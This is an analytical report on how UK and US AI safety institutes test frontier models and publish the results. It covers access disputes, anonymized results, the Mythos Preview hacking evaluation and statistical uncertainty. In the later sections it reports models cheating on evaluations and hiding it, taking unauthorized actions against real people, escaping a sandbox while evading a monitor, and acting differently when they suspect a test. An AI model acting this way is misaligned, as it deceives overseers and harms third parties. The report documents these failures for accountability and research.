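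A policy like this would explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and so would the company's statement about working with the government on access. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far. But Anthropic declined to comment, and it could have had its own reasons for withholding the model.

The companies could presumably have refused, since this was a request and not an order. But even without an explicit threat, they could have taken the possibility of export controls into account. In June, Commerce had used export controls to make Anthropic cut off every foreign national, which would include most of AISI's staff. The senators raised the same problem in their letter, asking what legal authority officials have when they press a company, even informally, to change a model while raising the prospect of export controls.

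The security argument for giving American officials access before their allies has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional group that can run it increases the risk that it might leak. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and a flaw that American officials fix quietly at home could remain unfixed in Britain. The argument supports delaying a close ally's access by days or weeks while the most urgent repairs go out, but not withholding it permanently.

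Shutting AISI out could also make American models less safe. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of GPT-5.6 and of Mythos and Fable, respectively, each list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This may partly reflect what each institute allows companies to publish, since CAISI might have found weaknesses that remain secret. Still, AISI clearly found problems that the developers considered worth fixing.

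On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. According to The Straits Times, neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented, so this report was less certain than the earlier one. It also left the long-term rules unsettled. Two days later, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a message to OpenAI and Anthropic might not be enough to let them share a covered model.

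### When no government body can confirm a result

A government institute needs both access to a model and permission to speak about it to publicly confirm what the model can do. In 2026, the two main institutes each lost one of these. The table shows what this meant for three powerful models around their release.

| Model | Could AISI test it? | Was CAISI free to publish? | Who could confirm a result? |
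|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Yes | No halt reported yet | AISI, which published findings within a week |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Yes, before release | Reportedly not | AISI, if its agreement with OpenAI allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | No | Reportedly not | No government body, unless Washington made an exception |

Suppose Anthropic had claimed in mid-September that Mythos 5.1 could take over a well-defended corporate network. Some part of the US government had probably tested the model, if the official's account of the policy is right, but CAISI had reportedly been told not to publish. AISI was free to publish but had no results to report. The EU AI Office can demand access to models on the European market, but Anthropic could argue that this doesn't cover a model offered only to American organizations. A bank in London or Frankfurt would have had to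 rely on Anthropic, or on an American organization that was using the model and willing to talk about it.

CAISI might have passed its results to AISI privately. The two institutes have a memorandum on sharing research and testing. But governments normally share sensitive findings on the understanding that the recipient won't publish them without permission, and British freedom-of-information law exempts confidential information from another state. Even with permission, AISI would only have repeated an American result. It couldn't have answered questions about how the test went or whether the model had enough attempts.

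International cooperation on testing methods does not give governments access to models either. In November 2024, CAISI founded a network of government bodies that works on the science of testing, and the group has agreed on good practices for automated evaluations, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Its members could all run the same hacking test in the same way, but only on models they can get.

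AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, as Stan reports. This was useful because people might otherwise have taken AISI's silence to mean that it had tested Mythos 5.1 and found either nothing worth mentioning or something too alarming to publish. The admission revealed no secret, because Anthropic had already announced the model. CAISI could make a similar statement about the halt by publishing the instruction, or at least by explaining which kinds of report it covers.

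### Who approves AISI's publications?

No public document appears to name the person who approves AISI's reports. The institute has described what it tends to publish and what it holds back, but that description doesn't show whether its director, a senior civil servant or a minister gives final approval.

AISI's legal position suggests that a minister could stop a report. It is a directorate of a government department, with no separate legal existence, and its staff are civil servants who work for ministers. British law and practice give more protection to official statistics. A department's chief statistician decides which statistics to release and when, so a minister can't delay bad unemployment figures. AISI's test results aren't official statistics, and nothing comparable seems to protect them.

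It isn't clear which minister would decide. The Cabinet Office took over dealings with AISI in July and answered reporters' questions about Mythos 5.1 in September. But AISI's website still lists the institute as part of the former science department, including on the page for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), a study AISI published on October 23.

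That study is a good sign that AISI is independent in practice. It examines why Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July. In re-creations of the test, the model often went ahead with an attack even though it stated, when researchers asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The finding embarrassed a company whose cooperation AISI needs and drew renewed attention to a failure at AISI. The institute published the study under the researchers' names less than two weeks after the reported American reversal, so any worry a minister had about upsetting Anthropic or Washington didn't prevent publication.

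But Mythos 5 was already in use outside Anthropic by then. Publishing a report on an unannounced model would be harder, because the developer could object that it exposed commercial secrets and the White House could withdraw AISI's access again. British ministers would have to weigh publishing the report against the risk of losing the chance to test the next model.

AISI is also closer to the prime minister than CAISI has usually been to the president. Jade Leung, one of its leaders, has advised the prime minister on AI while working at the institute, and a former AI chief at GCHQ served as its interim director. These connections probably help AISI get its findings taken seriously, but they also make it possible for someone in Downing Street to informally discourage a report. The public learned of the halt at CAISI because people inside the US government talked to a newspaper, and it would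 probably learn of a British halt only if officials there did the same.

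## How institutes have confirmed results in public

CAISI has said only that it tested some unreleased models, without naming them. AISI published a detailed report on Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was keeping the model from the public. Most of the institutes' other statements fall between these two in how much they disclose. They leave out the models' names, combine results from many models, or appear only after a launch.

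### Counts without names

On May 5, 2026, NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". The total may include testing before release, testing after release and "other research", since the sentence just before it mentions all three. CAISI may also have evaluated the same model several times. Readers can therefore conclude only that CAISI had tested at least two unreleased models, though some news stories claimed more.

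In May 2024, AISI's chair wrote in its *Fourth progress report* that the institute had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed", a test the chancellor had already announced in the budget. The chair didn't name the model or give a result, but promised to share more about this kind of testing later.

Statements like these show that developers are giving the institutes early access. They also carry little risk, since they reveal no company's secrets.

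### Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow

On the same day as that progress report, May 20, 2024, AISI published its first test results. They covered five large language models from major developers, all of which the public was already using. AISI hid their names and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It tested four things:

- **Hacking.** AISI used 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students, and 10 that its own experts wrote so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The best models solved more than half of the high-school challenges but struggled with the university ones.
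- **Chemistry and biology.** On more than 600 private questions, most of the models did about as well as experts with PhD-level training. Yellow gave incomplete answers more often than the others.
- **Working alone on software tasks.** Purple and Blue completed 20% to 40% of the tasks that would take a human engineer less than an hour, and Green completed less than 10%. No model finished any of the long tasks, which could take a human up to 20 hours.
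- **Safeguards.** Green answered up to 28% of one set of harmful questions without any trickery. When AISI used simple attacks, every model it tested gave in at least once in five attempts on almost every question.

AISI gave each developer the detailed findings for its own model but identified the models to the public only by color. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders didn't know whether AISI had tested the latest versions. A school choosing a chatbot that spring would have had good reason to avoid the model called Green but couldn't have known which one it was, and Green's developer didn't have to answer questions about it.

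Because people could use all five models, a determined outsider could have run the public challenges on likely candidates and tried to match the scores. Nobody could do that with an unreleased model. Hiding its name is also less useful. A result for "Purple" can confirm a company's claim only if readers can guess which model it is, perhaps because only one company has announced a model that powerful, and then the color doesn't protect the company.

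### Trends across many models

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, combines two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. It focuses on language models that developers released between 2022 and October 2025, so it contains little, if anything, about unreleased models. AISI wrote that it wanted to show broad trends and not "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". It also withheld the details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse.

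In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the hacking tasks that AISI rates as apprentice level, and by late 2025 they completed about half. Their success rate on software tasks that would take a human at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. Their success rate on tests of skills they would need to copy themselves to other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

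These figures can be used to judge claims about an unreleased model. In January 2026, a company claiming that its new model could complete half of hour-long software tasks would have been describing ordinary progress, while a claim about month-long tasks would have deserved more suspicion. But a trend can also make people too skeptical. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and in the spring Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Anyone using the trend to judge Anthropic's claims about Mythos would have been inclined to dismiss them.

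AISI didn't name the models in the report, but it said it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested. A reader who knew from another source that AISI had tested a certain model's safeguards by then would also know that AISI had found a way past them. AISI also found that one model took experts 40 times as much effort to break as another released six months earlier, but customers couldn't use this finding to choose between the two models without knowing their names.

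### Outside findings in a developer's system card

Developers often name the institutes as testers before the institutes say anything. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* named both institutes as testers of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, several weeks before the institutes published their results.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published when it announced the model on April 7, 2026, summarizes an outside evaluation of how well "an early snapshot" of the model could hack. The model was the first to complete an attack on a simulated corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. It could also use known weaknesses to escape a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to contain it. But it failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial site, and it couldn't find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date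 sandbox.

Anthropic didn't name the tester. It was probably AISI, whose report six days later described very similar tests in similar language. If so, the differences between the two accounts show what can change when a developer summarizes an institute's work. Anthropic wrote that the model "solved" the corporate network but didn't say how often, while AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI also estimated that the task would take a human 20 hours.

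Not all of these differences favor the company. "Over 10 hours" makes the achievement sound smaller than AISI's figure does, and Anthropic reported both failures and the warning that the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also included the sandbox results, which people who read only AISI's April 13 report would have missed. But Anthropic chose what to include, and readers couldn't check its summary until AISI published.

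### The joint reports of late 2024

The American and British institutes tested two models together in 2024 and published a report on each. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that they had never before shared results from parallel tests of this kind. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* came out on November 19, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and its *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on December 18, 13 days after OpenAI's release. "Pre-deployment" refers to when the institutes did the testing, and the developers got the findings before launch.

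The reports named the models and gave scores. For comparison, the institutes also tested other models from the same two companies.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
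| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the American institute's hacking test, Claude did slightly worse than the best comparison model and o1 did better. In the British institute's test, Claude did better and o1 did worse. Some of these gaps are tiny (32.5% and 35% differ by one challenge out of 40), and NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. Even so, someone who read only one institute's results could have misjudged either model.

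The comparison scores also changed between the two reports. In December, the institutes compared o1 with the same four models they had scored in November. The best of the four got 46% in the British hacking test, up from 36%, while their best score in the American test of improving AI models fell from 57% to 49%. The institutes had adapted their software because the version of o1 they received had trouble using tools, which may explain some of the change. They wrote that a version better suited to using tools might do better, and that they were making no claims about other versions.

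AISI withheld its biology findings for both models, saying only that it wasn't publishing them "at this time". The US institute published some of its findings. It found that both models performed about as well as comparable models on research questions and improved when they could use specialist biology software. The two governments therefore made different decisions about what to disclose about the same models, in the area where secrecy is easiest to justify.

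Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute test o1's hacking ability, and their involvement didn't stop the institute from publishing a score. That precedent is relevant now that the American tests of covered frontier models are classified.

AISI has continued to publish reports on named models that people can already use. Its report on GPT-5.5 came out on April 30, 2026, when the model was generally available (Willison, 2026).

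### AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program that gave it to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. These organizations would use it to find and fix flaws before criminals had anything similar. Anthropic called the model "unreleased" and said it didn't plan to make it generally available.

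AISI published its own results on April 13, when only Anthropic, its partners and a few testers could run the model. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reported three main results:

- Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.
- It was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.
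- It never finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves the kind of systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computers in that network, so AISI couldn't tell how good it was at attacking the industrial part.

AISI also described the test conditions. It told the model to attack and gave it network access. Nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had a way in, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

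Anthropic's claims were broader, and AISI's published tests covered only some of them.

| What Anthropic claimed | What AISI's April report adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a leap beyond earlier ones at hacking | It was the best model AISI had tested, averaging 22 steps against 16 | Confirmed, though the size of the leap depends on the test |
| It can find and exploit flaws without human help | It did so on simulated networks, after testers told it to attack and gave it access | Confirmed under those conditions |
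| It is better than all but the most skilled humans at this work | It solved most expert-level challenges, but AISI reported no direct contest with humans | Partly supported |
| In the wrong hands, such abilities could severely harm economies and public safety | It can attack weakly defended systems, and AISI didn't know about well-defended ones | Qualified |
| It found thousands of serious flaws in real software, including every major operating system and browser | No published test | Untested |
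| Anthropic engineers with no security training used it to produce working attacks overnight | No published test | Untested |

The most alarming claim was about real software. AISI's report neither supported nor contradicted it, so outsiders still had to rely mostly on Anthropic.

Some other evidence came from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which described a few flaws in detail, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's maintainers had fixed that flaw, so outsiders could examine it. But more than 99% of the flaws that Anthropic said it had found were still unfixed, and publishing their details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

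As a partial solution, Anthropic published hashes for some of the secret flaws. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether the codes match. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. A match would prove that Anthropic hadn't invented the flaw after the announcement. But nobody could tell from the hash in April whether the flaw was real or serious. An institute with access to the documents could have judged that, but neither AISI nor CAISI is known to have checked them.

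Anthropic's own documents also qualify one of its most striking numbers. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while Opus 4.6 did so only twice in several hundred attempts. According to the system card, almost all of the successful attacks used the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's normal protections. Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

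#### The version AISI tested

In May, AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and said its April tests were of an earlier version. The newer checkpoint finished the corporate network attack in six of ten attempts, twice as often as before. It also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had previously done, in three of ten attempts.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says the stronger version is the one Anthropic gave its partners on April 7. If that is right, AISI's April report was accurate about the model it tested but understated the capabilities of the version the partners already had. Readers could have worked out part of this in April, because Anthropic's system card said that the outside tests used an early snapshot, while most of Anthropic's own results came from the final one. AISI's report referred to the model only as "Claude Mythos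 Preview".

The mix-up affected the public argument about whether Anthropic was exaggerating. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI had found, at the end of April, that GPT-5.5 reached a similar level to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate network test in three of ten attempts, the same as the early Mythos. Anyone could use GPT-5.5, and no catastrophe had followed, so skeptics asked why access to Mythos needed to be restricted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that some of these comparisons used the early version. The skeptics were right about that version, but Anthropic's partners were using a different one.

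#### What later evidence added

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and assessed Anthropic's claim in two parts. It found strong evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws. It combined about 15 sets of tests, including AISI's, and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws was weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organizations rose to well over twice the 2025 level in April and kept rising in May. But Project Glasswing had also funded the search with up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, received results from Mythos Preview that contained one minor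 flaw and four false alarms.

This kind of review depends on institutes publishing actual scores. If AISI had said only that it agreed with Anthropic, Epoch AI couldn't have combined AISI's results with anyone else's. AISI's scores for models that people could use, such as Opus 4.6, also gave outsiders something familiar to compare Mythos with.

People emphasized different parts of AISI's report. In their letter to businesses, British ministers stressed the improvement over earlier models. Quinn, a technology journalist, wrote that the "jury is still out" on whether the model was the fundamental threat Anthropic described. Both fairly described AISI's findings, since a model can be much better than its predecessors and still fail against a good defense.

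AISI's April report was also limited to hacking. Anthropic said it had given the model to outside groups, including government organizations, to test for other dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The report doesn't mention whether AISI did any of that testing, or whether the model cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* later described cheating as a problem in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

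### When AISI published its own mistakes

On August 4, 2026, AISI disclosed the 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to Cyber Daily. AISI's *Incident Report* adds that the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and that the behavior occurred in ten runs. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

Outsiders could already use the two models responsible, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI tested them with the hacking filters switched off. The public statement was therefore about versions that ordinary customers couldn't get. It was also about what the models did without being asked, while most of the institutes' reports cover what models can do when testers tell them to.

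AISI criticized itself for not reconsidering its practice of allowing internet access as models became more capable, and for running the test without live monitoring that could have stopped it. In some runs, AISI's faulty instructions led the model to believe it couldn't finish the task without going beyond its intended scope, but the model also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI published a longer technical report and said it planned an independent review by METR.

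Companies had disclosed similar incidents that summer, and some commentators wondered whether it was all a stunt to show off powerful new products, according to Out-Law. That explanation doesn't fit AISI well, because it had no product to sell and the disclosure made it look careless. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, responded that detecting such problems afterwards "will not be enough" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

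The disclosure is weaker evidence of AISI's independence than it looks, because this incident would have been hard to keep quiet. The models had contacted strangers on the internet, and AISI had to tell GitHub and others what had happened. If AISI found something equally alarming about an unannounced model in a properly sealed test, only the institute, the developer and perhaps a few officials would know.

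On September 28, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took similar unauthorized actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### What readers learn from each kind of statement

| Kind of statement | Example | Could the public use the model that day? | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of tests | CAISI, May 2026 | Not all of them | CAISI has had access to some unreleased models |
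| Anonymized results | AISI, May 2024 | Yes | What leading models can do, but not which model did what |
| Pooled trends | AISI, December 2025 | Mostly yes | How fast abilities are improving, which helps in judging whether a claim is plausible |
| Summary in a system card | Anthropic, April 2026 | No | What outside testers found, in the developer's words |
| Report soon after release | US and UK institutes, November and December 2024 | Yes | A named model's scores, with comparisons |
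| Report on a withheld model | AISI, April 2026 | No | A named model's scores and the test conditions, from people outside the company |
| Incident report | AISI, August 2026 | Not in the form AISI tested | How named models misbehaved, and what the testers did wrong |

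## What a confirmed result establishes

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a test even when an institute reports it accurately. In 2025, for example, two honestly reported scores for one OpenAI model differed by about 15 percentage points.

### Two scores for OpenAI's o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 and claimed it had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested the released model and found that it solved about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

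OpenAI hadn't invented its figure, which Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said came from running o3 with an aggressive amount of computing power. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that matched Epoch AI's, as BusinessGhana notes, but the higher one got the attention. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better scaffolding, given the model more computing power per problem, or tested it on a different set of problems (180 in the older version of FrontierMath, 290 in the newer one). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark, said the public o3 was a different model from the one it had tested earlier.

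If a government institute had watched OpenAI's test and confirmed the 25%, its statement would have been accurate but would have misled anyone deciding whether to pay for o3. Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, was "pretty sure there is no publicly accessible way" to get that performance.

Epoch AI's test didn't refute the 25% either, because it used a different setup and apparently a different model. People often suggest checking claims about an unreleased model once it launches, but a low score then may only show that the company launched something weaker or cheaper to run.

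Who ran the test also matters. OpenAI produced the 25% score itself, on a benchmark it had paid for, and it had the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission even to reveal the company's involvement, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The Decoder reported that Glazer believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" without running its own test.

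Tools can make a large difference to a score even when the model's name stays the same. OpenAI said that its smaller o3-mini solved over 32% of the FrontierMath problems when prompted to use Python. Epoch AI got 11% with its own scaffolding, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. The benchmark can change too. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so earlier scores aren't directly comparable with later ones.

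FrontierMath is now too easy to show differences between the best models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on its hardest tier. But version and settings matter just as much in the hacking tests that governments now rely on.

### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On December 1, 2026, AISI confirmed that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network it had built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network, unlike the corporate one AISI used in April, had no planted way in.

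Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model started on an attacker's computer connected to the network but without a login. Its only instruction was to gain control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. The models formed hypotheses about the defenses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulations.

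| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's safety framework. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. AISI's test is evidence for the second criterion. The models had only a general goal and did original research to reach it, but the test conditions make it less clear that they carried out a full attack on a hardened target.

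The first complication is which version the result describes. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity help, and it offers a more permissive version to approved security professionals (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The name "GPT-6.2 Astra" therefore covers at least three versions. A skeptic who tried to repeat the test with an ordinary account would probably get refusals and might wrongly conclude that AISI had exaggerated.

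AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards turned off. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns in the abstract that the results don't reflect public use. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 to GPT-6 Astra still got through, but an attacker would need the model to keep cooperating for hours. AISI's result is most useful for judging what could happen if someone stole the model, broke its safeguards or misused trusted access.

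The setup error is a more serious problem for the "Critical" rating. A mistake in a router's configuration let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The models effectively started with a foothold in the network, so the test doesn't establish that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

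The network also had no human defenders, only automated protection. Other evidence suggests that the lack of human defenders matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported that the model averaged 100% success on simulated network attacks but only 52% on tasks about evading detection. It was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in, but only slightly better at evading detection, where Sol had scored 51%.

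AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. That probably gave the models fewer ways to break in, but also less to search through.

The models had no internet access, which made the task harder. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve them.

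AISI stated all these limits, but news coverage omitted some. Constantin's headline gives the time as five hours, but that was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, and the median was three times as long. Thesis9 also criticizes reports that the model did in five hours what had taken humans five months, because the humans had spent those months building the network and hadn't tried to break into it.

### How much can ten runs prove?

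A model can fail one run and succeed in the next under identical conditions, so a handful of runs gives only a rough idea of its true success rate. That is the share of runs in which it would succeed if testers repeated the test thousands of times. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for that rate:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of runs that succeeded, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Across many experiments, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true success rate.

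Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs in AISI's April test, so p is 0.3 and the part before the division sign is 0.492 ± 0.343. Dividing both ends of that range by 1.384 gives 0.108 and 0.603. The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%.

If the model succeeds in all 10 runs, p is 1 and the part before the division sign is 1.192 ± 0.192. Dividing by 1.384 gives a range of about 72% to 100%. The simpler formula in many textbooks would give 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that ten successes prove the model can never fail.

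| Successes | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The rows for 3 and 6 successes match the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested on the same network in the spring. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would still turn up about a quarter of the time, so the doubling is weak evidence that the newer version was better. The newer version also finished the industrial simulation, which the earlier one never did, and this is better evidence of improvement.

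Unfinished runs can also affect the estimated success rate. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, and AISI reasonably left it out. The other 11 runs all succeeded, which gives an interval of 74% to 100%. Counting the twelfth as a failure would have given 65% to 99%. Readers can only make this comparison if the institute reports how many runs it started.

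Refusals can matter even more. In a December report, AISI described tests of whether models could escape a weakly protected sandbox without alerting a monitor. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). But the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded in only about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is more useful for judging the model's ability, and the 16% figure for judging how often it would escape when asked.

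The Wilson interval accounts only for chance variation between runs. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs were on one network with the same faulty router, so they are good evidence that it can reliably beat that network but much weaker evidence about others. Repeating the same test a thousand times would narrow the interval but add little evidence about other networks. Running the model once on each of ten different networks would probably be more informative.

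For an attacker, though, an unreliable model may be good enough. If it succeeds 11% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A defender might notice the failed attempts, which is another reason to test models against active defenders.

### When a model cheats

Sometimes a model gets a high score without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in its "capture the flag" hacking tests. AISI defined cheating as breaking the rules or going outside the scope of the task to take a shortcut. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't the target and probed the testing software to see if it would leak the answer.

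All five models in the study, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used another AI model to check the records of each run for cheating. That model could miss some cases, so AISI treats its figures as minimums. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, which suggests that cheating depends a lot on how a developer trains its models.

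In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that it couldn't be solved. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI acknowledged that it could have worked against less secure systems.

Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. The models sometimes didn't mention what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often didn't mention the cheating. AISI couldn't check this for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it didn't have full access to their reasoning. A developer that withholds the chain of thought therefore makes a result harder to confirm.

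AISI has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result, and it says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in its published results. That is a good reason to trust the results, but reviewers may have missed some cheating. Zero Energy is especially hard to review because it has no intended solution to compare a model's steps against, so reviewers have to decide whether each unexpected step was within the rules.

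### When a model suspects a test

Models also increasingly recognize that they may be being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test how a model chooses to behave, not what it can do, so the finding casts more doubt on a report that Mythos 5.2 behaves well than on a report that it can hack.

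Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its own behavioral audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, not just considering the possibility, and that this affected a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

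A small experiment on a related model, Fable 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behavior. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if other models react as Fable 5.2 did, a good result on a behavior test may mostly show how a model behaves when there are signs that it is being tested.

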